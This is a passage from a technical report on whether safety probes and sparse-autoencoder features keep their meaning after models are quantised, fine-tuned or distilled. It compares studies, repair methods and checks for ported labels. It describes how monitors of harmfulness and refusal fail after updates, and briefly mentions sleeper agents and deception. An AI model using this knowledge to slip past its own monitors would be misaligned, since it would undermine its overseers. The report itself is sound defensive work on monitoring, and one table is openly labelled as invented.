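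Five of the twelve updates are quantisation methods. The others use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Duan used rank 16, so $A$ and $B$ together have less than 1 per cent as many numbers as a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix. He trained one adapter each for general instructions, refusal and the removal of personal data, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update, *QLoRA*, trains an adapter on top of a model already rounded to 4 bits, and Duan used it only for the refusal task.

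He trained the probes on the original models at six layers, five times per layer on different samples of the data, then tested them on the updated models. Three quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 combinations, or cells. A cell counts as a large drop if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05, and as a failure if the AUROC ends below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
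|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Frozen probes fail much more often after fine-tuning than after quantisation, whichever cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07 is used to define failure. Across that range, the failure rate stays below 7 per cent for quantisation and above 35 per cent for every kind of LoRA.

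The gap between LoRA and QLoRA is less certain. Duan concludes that adapting a quantised model is especially damaging, but the QLoRA row covers only refusal training, while the LoRA rows average over three tasks. The gap could arise because refusal training does more damage than the other two tasks.

The number of cells also makes the evidence look larger than it is. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight adapters, four for each model, and the five probes at one layer share most of their training data. Duan got similar results after training the refusal adapter with three different seeds, which gives the findings some support, but the exact percentages could easily differ for another set of fine-tunes.

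The properties differ as much as the updates do:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

A third of the cells behind each row are quantised models, where the probes' performance barely changed. Among fine-tuned models alone, the rate of large drops is 82 to 86 per cent for personal data and 8 to 12 per cent for refusal.

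Some of this difference comes from measuring the loss in AUROC. A probe that starts at 0.99 has to lose about 35 per cent of its $d'$ before its AUROC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.85 has to lose only 19 per cent. But going by the medians, the personal-data probes also lost more of their $d'$, roughly 31 per cent compared with 8 per cent for the refusal probes. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow, surface-level property that may lie along directions with little variance. In the example above, a small rotation can obscure that kind of signal.

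The high-stakes prompts are synthetic, made from matched templates, so their row is weak evidence about real conversations. Leaving them out raises the rate to 48 per cent for LoRA and 59 per cent for QLoRA. They do show that AUROC can understate how much a probe has worsened. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a threshold that allows one false alarm per hundred negative texts, the share of positive texts it caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

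Duan refitted probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to separate drift from lost signal. The refitted probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC, so most of the damage seems to be drift. But the sample is small, and the signal could have been lost in a few cells without changing the median much.

### Full post-training and larger models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that full post-training damaged probes less than LoRA did, even though LoRA changes a model lightly. Tsatsos trained XSTest probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by *distillation* (here, fine-tuning on 800,000 samples produced with its stronger model R1).

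The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on XSTest. On a second set of prompts, not used to train the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. If a 30-degree rotation were the only change and the classes had equal spread in every direction, a probe would keep $\cos 30^\circ$, or 87 per cent, of its $d'$. For the distilled models, the same calculation predicts 82 to 86 per cent, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Directions built from irrelevant labels rotated by similar amounts, so the angle is a poor indicator of whether a probe will fail.

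Earlier studies found similar results. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a truthfulness probe trained on the base version of Mistral 7B classified statements about cities in the instruction-tuned version with 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.9 per cent for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version itself. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that base-model probes could often predict answers that the chat model gave only when jailbroken.

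Probes can also keep working through much of pre-training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would succeed at a task. One trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint, although the AUROC of another probe design fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

The choice of property may explain why a light fine-tune broke more probes than full post-training, since Tsatsos tested only the kind of prompt that was most stable in Duan's tests. But a property that survives one set of updates can fail under another. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and 7B on 256 or 512 refusal examples, ordinary XSTest probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC (out of 100).

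Token position is a better candidate for explaining when frozen probes fail. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes that detect whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. On the tokens of the text itself, a probe carried over from the other version did almost as well as one trained on the model being tested, with an average gap in $d'$ of at most 0.15 at every depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the gap was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A gap of 1 would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.76.

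Duan reads the last token of a prompt in chat format, whereas Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens of the request without chat format. Laubrock's result would explain why Duan sees more damage, but so would Tsatsos's choice of the best layer for each probe. Nobody has tried both positions on the same updates. Until someone does, applying a monitor to the user's text looks safer than applying it where the answer starts, provided the monitored property belongs to the text and not to the answer.

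Laubrock also found that some signal was lost after post-training. In four of the six model families, native probes at the last token became weaker on at least one set of texts, by up to 0.9 in $d'$.

Tsatsos's probes ranked prompts about as well on the distilled models as before, but they raised more false alarms. He left the same probes at their default threshold, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests they flagged rose from 29–42 per cent to 38–68 per cent.

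Tsatsos's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and he ran them in 4-bit form. None of these experiments covers a frontier model or the long reinforcement learning that such models now go through. Tsatsos tried some checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations were almost identical to the base model's, so the results don't show whether a probe still works after activations change.

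### Repair without labels

If the signal has only drifted, a linear map can recover it. Duan runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the frozen probe. The probe rule for linear maps applies here, so one can compute $A^\top w$ once and use it as the new probe. The same map works for every other probe at that layer. In the worked example, $A$ rotates the activations back by 30 degrees, and the AUROC returns to 0.92.

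Duan tested this on 216 cells, fitting the map on separate prompts. The probe was still good enough in 105 of them, and the map repaired the other 111. Duan counts a repair as successful if it recovers half of the lost AUROC or brings it above 0.70, which is a low bar for a probe that started at 0.95. Actual recovery was much better. Personal-data probes started at an AUROC of 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861. Harmfulness probes ended slightly above where they began.

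Two controls show that the pairing matters. A random orthogonal matrix made the probes much worse, and so did a map fitted on shuffled pairs, in which each new activation is matched with the old activation from a different prompt. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, an affine map fitted without labels restored probe performance in all nine cases tested, which provides some independent support.

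Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but he judged the repairs by AUROC, which can't show whether recalibration is needed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and recalibration normally keeps that order. Anyone who uses the map on a real monitor should still check the false-alarm rate.

The repair needs the old model's activations. An outside auditor may lose access to them when a developer withdraws a model, but saving them in advance takes little space. For a model with 3,584 coordinates per activation, 10,000 prompts at one layer take about 72 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Checking that the map works for a particular probe is harder and still requires a small labelled test set, because the map can't restore a signal that the update destroyed and may fit poorly along directions that hardly vary in the unlabelled text. Duan's results come from a single-author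 study of two small models after light fine-tuning, and a linear map may describe the change less well after long post-training.

### Predicting which probes will fail

A team with many probes and frequent updates may not have time to retest every probe. Duan therefore trained models to predict each probe's change in AUROC from information available before anyone runs the updated model. The inputs include the type of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and the distance between the two classes relative to their spread.

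He compared these predictors with lookup tables, which simply return the average drop seen before for, say, the same property and layer. Each test left something out of the training data. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes:

| Left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
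| One of the two models | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The learned predictor does better than the lookup tables every time, but it falls short of the 0.05 margin Duan set in advance when the model is new, which is the case someone with a different model would face. The result for a new family of updates is probably too favourable, because when Duan leaves out LoRA as a separate add-on, the merged version stays in the training data and damages almost exactly the same probes. A predictor that is given the purpose of the fine-tuning can use this similarity, while the lookup tables have no entry for the omitted family.

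Most of the predictive power comes from the type of update, the property and the layer. In an ablation, these three alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding all the other measurements raised it to 0.70. The ranking is still useful for deciding which probes to test first. Duan estimates that a team able to recheck only 30 per cent of its probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following the predictor than by using the alternatives he compared.

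### Distances to anchor examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid the old coordinates altogether. They choose a fixed set of texts $a_1, \dots, a_k$, called *anchors*, and describe each activation by its angles to the anchors' activations:

$$r_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{h(x)^\top h(a_j)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert\,\lVert h(a_j) \rVert}\right), \qquad j = 1, \dots, k$$

The probe reads these $k$ numbers instead of the activation. Rotating a model's whole activation space turns $h(x)$ and $h(a_j)$ together, so the angles between them stay the same. The list has $k$ entries whatever the model's width. In the main version, $h$ concatenates the activations of all the layers, so layers don't have to be paired between models. Moving a probe to a new model then requires only running the 300 or 600 anchors through the new model, without labels, a fitted map or access to the old model.

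They tested this on chat models from several families. The last column shows a probe from another model, chosen because it worked best on the remaining source models:

| What the probe predicts (AUROC) | Ordinary native probe | Native probe with anchors | Carried probe with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
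| Unsafe exchange, BeaverTails | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe exchange, Toxic-chat | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Probes can transfer well between models of very different sizes. On MMLU, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.95 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.96 for the larger model's own probe.

These are strong results for a method that fits nothing to the target, but MMLU may be an easy test. A model also represents the option it is about to choose, and when that option is usually correct, the probe could be detecting the choice rather than the truth. This would fit the failure on TruthfulQA, which comes mostly from Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the fewest correct answers. Every carried probe was near chance on that model, even though its native probe worked well.

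Carried probes can also fail on capable models. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a carried probe for identifying correct MATH solutions scored 0.52, barely above chance, while a native probe with anchors scored 0.79. The method includes no warning for this failure.

Anchors also helped when Bakker and Louizos updated the model under an XSTest probe. The table gives the points of AUROC lost, out of 100:

| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Anchors, six layers joined | Anchors, single layer |
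|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, 4-bit quantisation | 3.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LoRA or QLoRA | 8.0–9.8 | 3.3–4.2 | 4.0–7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit quantisation | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA or QLoRA | 4.8–8.1 | 0.1–1.2 | 6.5–13.0 |

Invariance to rotation doesn't seem to be the reason. In this experiment, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the old model, so rotating the updated model's activations would change their angles to the anchors. When they ran the anchors through the updated model instead, which should cancel the effect of a rotation, the six-layer probes did about the same or worse.

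Joining the layers may matter more than the anchors. With a single layer, anchored probes did no better than ordinary ones on the fine-tuned 7B model, and usually did worse. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on all six layers, which would show how much the anchors contribute. It also leaves out Duan's realignment, so a team that still has the old activations can't use it to tell which of the two methods would preserve more of a probe's accuracy.

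## How can one tell whether a ported feature still means the same thing?

Researchers can test whether a probe detects its concept in a new model if they still have some of its labelled examples. A latent has no labelled examples, only a name that somebody chose after reading the texts that activated it in the old model. Saying that the latent "means the same" in the new model can be a claim about the inputs that activate it, its direction, its effect on the output, or its role in the model's computation, and any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

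### Four criteria and how each can mislead

One can compare inputs by running both models on the same text and correlating the latent's activations. Another method, *detection scoring*, tests the latent's label. A judge, usually a language model, uses the label to guess which texts activate the latent. If half of the texts do, random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

A good detection score shows that a latent's label fits the texts that activate it, but not that the model uses the concept. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 model with random weights, and some of the latents still scored highly. This is possible because even a random network gives each token its own activation, so a latent for one word is easy to describe.

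Researchers compare directions by the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors and often count 0.7 or more as a match, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. The comparison needs common coordinates or a map between the models. It is also useless for an SAE reused unchanged, because the decoder vector is identical in both models and the similarity is 1 however much the model has changed.

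In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer a quick measure of a latent's effect on output. They multiply the latent's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The *output score* is roughly the rise in probability of the best-ranked token on the list. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also on the list.

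In the Gemma 2 models, few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it only makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent makes the model write about hair (output score 0.81), but its input score is zero. A name based on a latent's activating texts may therefore be a poor guide to what the latent does, even in the model it came from.

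The output score can also make a latent look more stable than it is. A latent near the last layer can raise the probability of "hair" directly through the unembedding matrix, so it may have the same effect after an update that changed every layer before it. Arad and colleagues find that both scores are usually low in the middle layers, where most of the dictionaries in this report are. A latent there may act through later layers, and these scores can't measure that effect.

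Testing the last criterion, a latent's role in the computation, requires removing the latent on texts where it is active, recording which later latents and predictions change, and comparing those changes between models. If nothing changes, the latent may still contribute, because other latents may serve the same function, as in Anthropic's sleeper agent.

### How much two dictionaries differ when the model has not changed

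Two dictionaries can differ even if the models they are trained on are identical. This complicates an obvious check on a ported latent, which is to train a native dictionary on the new model and look for the latent's counterpart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how much SAEs trained on one model differ when only the random seed that sets the initial weights changes. They used the same data in the same order for each SAE.

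Latents with the same index in the two SAEs are unrelated, so Paulo and Belrose match latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They run it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if both runs pair it with the same latent and both similarities are at least 0.7.

For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the output of a feed-forward layer, shared only about 30 per cent of their latents. For Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, the figure was 42 per cent. An earlier post from the researchers' organisation, EleutherAI, gives 53 per cent for a similar pair. Some unshared latents were meaningful. One had an accurate label, "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", while its closest partner in the other SAE was active on fragments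 of longer words.

Suppose a dictionary trained on a new version of Llama contains matches for 28 per cent of the old latents. A second dictionary trained on the old version would have matched about 30 per cent, so the low figure is little evidence that the update replaced most of the model's features.

The baseline depends heavily on the kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated each latent's *reappearance probability*, the share of the other runs that contain a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if this is at least 95 per cent and unstable if it is at most 5 per cent. They repeated the measurement for other designs:

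| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Larger dictionaries share fewer latents between runs. Longer training helps, but a tenfold increase in data to 10 billion tokens still left about 8 per cent of the TopK latents unstable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93 per cent of latents matched between runs of a much smaller SAE, with only 15 latents.

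The reappearance probability $p$ determines what a missing match is worth. Suppose an update removes 10 per cent of features, and a removed feature never has a match. For a latent that has none, the probability that its feature is gone is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,(1-p)}$$

This is 69 per cent for a latent with $p = 0.95$ and 14 per cent for one with $p = 0.3$, barely above the initial 10 per cent.

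Estimating $p$ takes several training runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a substitute that needs only one. Their classifier uses six statistics from a run on Pythia-70M to predict which latents are stable, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor is how close a latent is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and latents in crowded regions are more stable. The classifier also works on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it does worse than chance unless the statistics are rescaled.

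Lim and colleagues also found that latents that match in direction are active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Within one model, a match is therefore good evidence that two latents respond to the same inputs, but the lack of a match is poor evidence that their inputs differ.

An old latent with no single match may also survive as a mixture of several new ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same subspace, even though they don't match individually. Before concluding that a concept is lost, one can test whether several native latents together predict the old latent's activation.

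A shared seed can make two SAEs match better than independent ones would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed, so comparisons within that suite may overstate how well features match. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of another SAE design to shared initialisation.

### An old direction with a new job

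Even if a feature's direction matches perfectly between two models, they may use it differently. The clearest example is in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025), which studied backtracking, where a reasoning model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. The reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek distilled from R1 using Llama 3.1 8B as the base model.

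The reasoning model answered 300 questions, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. Ward and colleagues ran both models on these texts and recorded activations at layer 10, from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack. This window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence, before any "Wait" appears. For each model, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation over all sentences from the average over these windows.

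The base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so they would pass the 0.7 rule. The base model's vector causes about as much backtracking as the reasoning model's own when added to the reasoning model, but neither vector causes any when added to the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning connected a representation the base model already had to a new behaviour.

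The vector barely favours the word "Wait" when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so it does more than push the model towards that word. It also had a much larger effect than random noise, the average activation, or vectors for other reasoning steps, though the noise had some effect too. The outcome measure is a rough count of words such as "wait" and "hmm". Ward and colleagues read the sentences it flagged and judged 83 per cent to be real backtracking. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements, the count's precision falls from 63 to 48 per cent under strong steering, so the largest effects are probably overstated.

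The vector may have failed in the base model simply because that model doesn't write the kind of long deliberation in which backtracking makes sense. A stricter test would have the base model continue a half-finished reasoning text, with and without the vector.

Nobody knows what the direction represents. It is active on a large share of ordinary text and detects backtracking poorly, so Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals backtracking depends on. Their evidence comes from one pair of models, but it shows that a direction can pass a geometric test and strongly steer the new model without having had that role in the old one.

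Venhoff and colleagues tested how far old mechanisms can explain new reasoning. They let a base model write the answer and steered it wherever its next token differed from the reasoning model's choice. At each of those points, they used a small SAE on the reasoning model to pick a type of reasoning step, then applied a vector trained for that step to the base model. This closed about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores for models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but only 11 per cent for models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning and almost none for the pair that Ward and colleagues studied.

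Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply have trained badly for the distilled models. If the inference is right, a label for a reasoning step should be more likely to stay accurate after reinforcement learning than after distillation, but they did not test any ported labels.

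### Does a frozen dictionary show changes in the model alone?

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses an old SAE to measure how fine-tuning changes a model. It fine-tunes the 1-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 on four tasks and passes the activations from before and after through the same Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. The table shows the average cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning, for the raw activations and for the 262,000 latents.

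| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: latents | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper argues that because the SAE's weights are frozen, any change in the latents reflects a real shift in the model. This is true in a narrow sense, since a fixed function always gives the same output for the same input. But the size of the change and its description depend on the dictionary.

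A large drop in the table could come from many small changes that push scores just below the threshold. If every latent in a set has a threshold of 1 and a score of 1.02 on some token, and fine-tuning lowers half the scores to 0.98 and leaves the rest alone, half the latents switch off. The cosine similarity between the old and new latents then falls to 0.71, although no score moved by more than 4 per cent.

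The drop in the latents' similarity could also be real. A large component common to all text can keep the raw activations similar even if everything specific to one text has changed, just as it can hide the drift of a concept's axis. So comparing the activations or the latents is not enough to tell whether the drop is real. One test would be to add random vectors of the same size as the fine-tuning shift to the old activations and measure how far the latents' similarity falls. The paper, however, perturbs the activations only along directions in which fine-tuning moved them.

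A concept that fine-tuning introduces can also activate an old latent for something else. Suppose the new concept's direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the encoder vector of a latent for program code. A shift of length 4 in that direction raises the latent's score by 1.2, which may be enough to activate it on text that contains no code. In the paper's sentence and mathematics tasks, neither of which involves programming, latents for code are the largest group that the perturbations switch on or off at layer 22. The paper concludes that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features, but the dictionary could equally be representing something new with the closest latents it has.

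The paper's appendix shows that the results depend on the size of the dictionary. For the same fine-tuned tool-calling model at layer 22, the share of affected latents classed as irrelevant to the task is 42.5 per cent with a dictionary of 16,000 latents, 26 per cent with 65,000 and 12 per cent with 262,000.

The claim that safety training acts unusually early in the network is even weaker. It rests on 30 affected latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the method lists ten latents for every direction it flags as unusual, so the comparison is between three directions and one. Measured by the similarity of the latents, safety training changed layer 22 far more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

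### Old latents on new inputs

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) confirm for six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that a base SAE usually reconstructs a chat model's activations well. They propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones.

To test this, they select the tokens on which the base and chat activations differ most, those with a cosine similarity below 0.9, which make up 13 to 17 per cent of all tokens. Of the latents active in either model on such a token, only 10 to 50 per cent are active in both. The SAE's reconstruction error is 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. They take this smaller error as evidence that the old dictionary captures what is specific to the chat model.

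The second result is less impressive than it sounds. If two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 20 per cent of their squared length. Any SAE with a 10 per cent error would therefore score below 0.5, whether or not it described the change well. The low overlap also needs a baseline, for the same reason as in the Gemma 3 study.

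Their experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more convincing. In each model, they found the 64 latents of the base SAE whose activation rises most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only 5 latents were on both lists. They then combined each list's decoder vectors to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, and used the result to steer the chat model:

| Latents chosen from | Similarity to the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
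|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | below 5% |

The old dictionary's vectors can therefore control a behaviour that the base model lacked, if one chooses them by their activity in the chat model. Galichin and colleagues interpret this as a new use of existing concepts. However, a similarity of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, so something new could make up part of the rest. The two lists also come from different prompt formats (the chat template in one model and a plain line break in the other), which could explain some of their differences.

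The ported dictionary still works, but 59 of the 64 latents that respond most to harmful requests in the chat model are not among the top 64 in the base model. Labels for those 59 based on the texts that activate them in the base model would probably not mention harmful requests. What Galichin and colleagues call feature drift is a change of meaning by the first criterion.

### The case for stability and the case for doubt

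One view is that ported features keep their meaning because a fine-tuned model starts with every direction its parent had, and its later layers initially read those directions in the same way. Fine-tuning then changes the weights little, and reusing a feature takes less change than building a new one. Evidence is consistent with this, including the steering results for OpenAI's persona latents. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly shifts a small subset of latents. Many reported changes may be noise, because two dictionaries for the same model can differ more than the model and its fine-tune do. On this view, a feature should keep its old label until there is evidence against it.

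A ported feature's meaning is open to doubt because developers fine-tune a model to change particular behaviours, and those are often the behaviours people want to monitor. If 99 per cent of latents keep their meaning, the remaining 1 per cent may include refusal and deception. Even a few altered weights in a later layer can give a direction a new effect without changing the direction itself. An old label can also pass a casual check while missing the feature's new use. Fine-tuning can also cause large changes. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of an image model made the old dictionary's reconstruction worse than guessing the average, and erased about 80 per cent of concepts by its measure.

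Much of this evidence is compatible, because the evidence for stability is strongest for a latent's direction, while the reasons for doubt are strongest about when the latent is active and how the model uses it. It seems reasonable to keep an old label provisionally if the latent is about subject matter, such as chemistry or French. Post-training deliberately changes refusal, persona and reasoning style, so researchers should check the labels of latents tied to these before relying on them.

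### Checking one latent

Suppose a base model's SAE has a latent labelled "someone asks to keep a secret", and a team wants to use it on the chat model.

The team first collects new texts by running the chat model on web pages, conversations and its own answers. The old examples can show that the latent still responds to secrets, but not whether it now also responds to something else. The sample should include weak and medium activations as well as the strongest, and some near misses, such as a recipe with a secret ingredient.

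Next, a person or a language model that hasn't seen the old label writes a new one from half of the texts. A separate judge then uses each label in turn to guess which of the remaining texts activate the latent. If the judge is given 100 active and 100 inactive texts, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so a difference of 15 points between labels is unlikely to be due to chance.

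The team then needs two more SAEs of the same type and size: a native one for the chat model, and a second one for the base model, trained on the same text as the first but from a different seed. In each, the team finds the latent whose activations correlate best with those of the ported latent. Both new SAEs must start from random weights, because one that continues training from the old SAE's weights will match it too easily. If training a second base SAE takes too much compute, the statistics that Lim and colleagues use can at least indicate whether the latent is likely to be stable.

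The last step is to intervene in both models, at strengths that disturb neutral text equally. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a useful design with three sets of texts, one written while steering with the latent and the other two while steering with random latents. A judge who doesn't know which set is which picks the one that fits the label, so chance is one in three. Removing the latent on texts where it is active and recording what changes in later layers gives some evidence about its role in the computation.

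The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Check | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the old label | 86% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the blind new label | – | 85% |
| Correlation with the best latent in the other SAE | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Judge picks the right set of steered texts | 80% | 78% |

Here the latent steers as before, but it is active on different texts. The native dictionary's correlation of 0.60 is evidence of a change only because the second base SAE reached 0.90. If the blind label is "someone asks to keep a secret, or the assistant declines to reveal its instructions", the team can keep steering with the latent, but a monitor that uses the old label would report the assistant's own refusals as requests for secrecy.

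If the judge had done no better than chance in both models, the team could not have told from the intervention whether the meaning had changed, because the latent would have had no visible effect in either. They would then have had to compare the latent's effects on later layers. If the judge had succeeded only in the chat model, the result would have resembled that for the backtracking vector, and the old label would have omitted the latent's most important effect.
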